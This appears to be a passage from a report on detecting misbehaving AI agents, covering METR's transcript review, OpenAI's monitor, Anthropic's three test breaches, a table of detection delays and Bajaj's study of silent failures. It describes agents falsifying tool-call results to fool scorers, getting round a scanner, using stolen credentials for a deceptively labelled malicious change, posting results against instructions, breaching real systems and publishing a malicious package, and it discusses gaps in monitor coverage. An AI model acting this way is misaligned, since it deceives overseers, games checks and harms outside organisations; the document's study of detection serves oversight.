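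METR's investigation shows how difficult it is to read runs on this scale. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to search them. Over six days at OpenAI, it used roughly $400,000 of computing credits, or about $300 per transcript, although the total also covers repeated analyses and the study of the message board.

GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with an innocent-looking description, and the model's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models behind the attack, responsible for about 5% of the agents, and METR could not rule out that the model had deliberately misled METR's investigators.

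The transcripts were not fully reliable. METR found that agents had falsified the recorded result of at least one tool call in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The falsifications were small, obvious tests, and the preparations for them were visible in the transcripts. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human reviewers, but METR could not rule out that it had missed subtler falsifications.

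OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the transcripts that METR received. Either way, the case strongly supports keeping a second record that agents cannot alter, such as the operating system events that MAScope collects.

### A monitor that was not watching the tests

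OpenAI was already using its monitor for long runs during the attack, but only for limited internal use of one model. It described the monitor in a post on July 20, the day it traced the attack to its own agents. OpenAI later reported that its monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on internal coding rather than research workloads. The first problem in July was therefore limited coverage, which a more accurate detector would not have fixed.

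Staff discovered the incidents that led to the monitor because they were watching an early, limited release. In one incident, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and the model then found a way around the scanner. OpenAI reports that the model said so openly in its reasoning and in its comments to the user. The blocked attempt was a useful signal because it showed the purpose of the later, less conspicuous steps.

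Some incidents had lasting effects even though they were noticed quickly. The model posted its results to a public code repository against instructions. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in the same competition cite it.

The first version of the monitor was deliberately cautious, and OpenAI has since adjusted it to interrupt people less often. OpenAI says this change did not weaken the safeguards.

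### Anthropic's three breaches

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its past hacking tests for cases in which its Claude models had reached the internet. On July 30, it disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs and found three incidents in which a model had gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's production systems. The earliest dated from April, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

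The three incidents involved only six runs. Tarre (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests*, explains that the instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access. The environment did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The models treated the real systems they came across as part of the exercise.

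These runs would have been hard to catch by looking for unusual sequences of steps, since breaking into systems was the assigned task. The clearest sign was the destination, as with the misdirected file in the purchasing system. An alarm on any connection to an outside address would have been a good check, because the runs should have made none. But people who believe an environment is sealed have little reason to watch for traffic leaving it.

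In one incident, a model published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public library of Python code. The package stayed there for about an hour, according to The National CIO Review's *Anthropic Finds Claude Accessed Real Organizations During AI Security Testing*. Anthropic paused its cyber evaluations and plans to monitor more transcripts.

News accounts disagree about how many of the affected organisations noticed the intrusions. GovTech's *Anthropic Discloses Three Unauthorized AI Cyber Intrusions* reports that neither Anthropic nor any of the organisations detected them at the time, while State of AI reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed. In both accounts, Anthropic found the breaches only by reviewing old runs.

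About one run in 23,500 was part of a breach. A detector that caught all six of these runs but also flagged 0.1% of the harmless ones would have raised 141 false alarms, which is manageable for a one-time review.

### How long each discovery took

The table shows the time from the first known abnormal act until someone or something noticed it, and the time from then until the first action that contained it.

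| Incident | Time to notice | Time from notice to containment | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| First message board at OpenAI (May 12) | About 2 weeks | About 40 days, when OpenAI took the server offline after an outage | An internal team saw the messages |
| Takeover of the package server (June 26) | About a day | 8 days | Automatic alarm for a port sweep |
| Break-in at Hugging Face, seen by Hugging Face (July 11) | At most 2 days | Within the same 2 days | Hugging Face caught the intrusion |
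| Break-in at Hugging Face, seen by OpenAI (July 11) | 9 days | Hugging Face had already cut off access | Staff followed up an alarm about other activity |
| Attacks on OpenAI's own systems (from July 9) | 10 days | About 5.5 hours | Automatic alarm for unusual identity calls |
| Earliest Anthropic breach (April) | About 12 to 17 weeks | The runs had already ended | Review of old runs |

Automatic alarms played a part in three of the six rows, but their speed varied widely. The fastest alarm, on June 27, led to the slowest response of the three, yet it would have counted as a success in a study that measured only detection delay.

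As far as is known, alarms also did little to end the main attack. Many of the agents, including all the main coordinators that METR identified, stopped running in the early hours of July 12, and METR does not know why. So activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents.

All these incidents happened during tests, training or internal research at two AI developers, often with safeguards switched off. A company that uses agents to buy office supplies has less capable attackers inside its system but probably also fewer people watching the logs, so the delays in the table are a poor guide to the delays it should expect.

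### Public incidents that raised no alert

A wider collection of cases suggests that failures without an alarm are common. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classed 19 of 36 public incidents (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people discovered the failure through an audit, a manual review or a complaint.

Bajaj drew the cases from court documents, regulatory filings, academic papers, press reports and companies' own accounts, so they are mostly severe. Few of the cases described in detail involve agents. The others include a lawyer who filed citations that ChatGPT had invented, and the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which dates from 1999. Bajaj doesn't count the agent cases and leaves multi-agent systems to future work. The 53% is therefore not an estimate of how often monitoring misses abnormal agents.

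The figure is also higher because Bajaj treats failures of the evaluation system itself as silent by definition. These account for five of the 19 silent cases. Without this category, 14 of 31 cases (45%) were silent. A second expert reviewed the type of failure Bajaj had assigned to 20 of the incidents and agreed on all of them, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

Bajaj makes a more useful distinction between two reasons for silence. Let M be the measurements that an operator has in place, and M* all the measurements that the available signals would allow. For a failing state s, let δ(s, M) be 1 if at least one measurement in M looks abnormal and 0 if none does. The blindness is

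- incidental if δ(s, M) = 0 but δ(s, M*) = 1, so that a monitor could have caught the failure but nobody had installed it
- structural if δ(s, M*) = 0, so that no monitor could have caught it from the available signals

Anthropic's breaches seem to have been discovered incidentally, because a later review found them in existing records. The discovery of OpenAI's message board was incidental at most, since staff had noticed it twice. That case is closer to what Bajaj calls an escalation breakdown, in which an alert fires but doesn't reach the right people. None of the 36 public cases falls into the category that contains such breakdowns. Bajaj could illustrate that category only with invented composites, perhaps because companies seldom describe these failures in public.

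Incidents that an alarm stops early are probably even less likely to become public. Suppose that agents cause 100 incidents and alarms stop 90 of them in time. If companies publish 3 of those 90 and 9 of the other 10, the alarms failed in 75% of the 12 public incidents but in only 10% of all incidents.

OpenAI's response to the outage of July 5 could easily have stayed out of the record. After an alarm went off, staff found the compromised server and took it offline the same day, and OpenAI reported the software flaw to the developer the next day. The public learned of this only after the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's report doesn't give the number of harmless port sweeps its tools had flagged before June 27, so outsiders cannot judge how unusual the alarm would have looked to the people on call.
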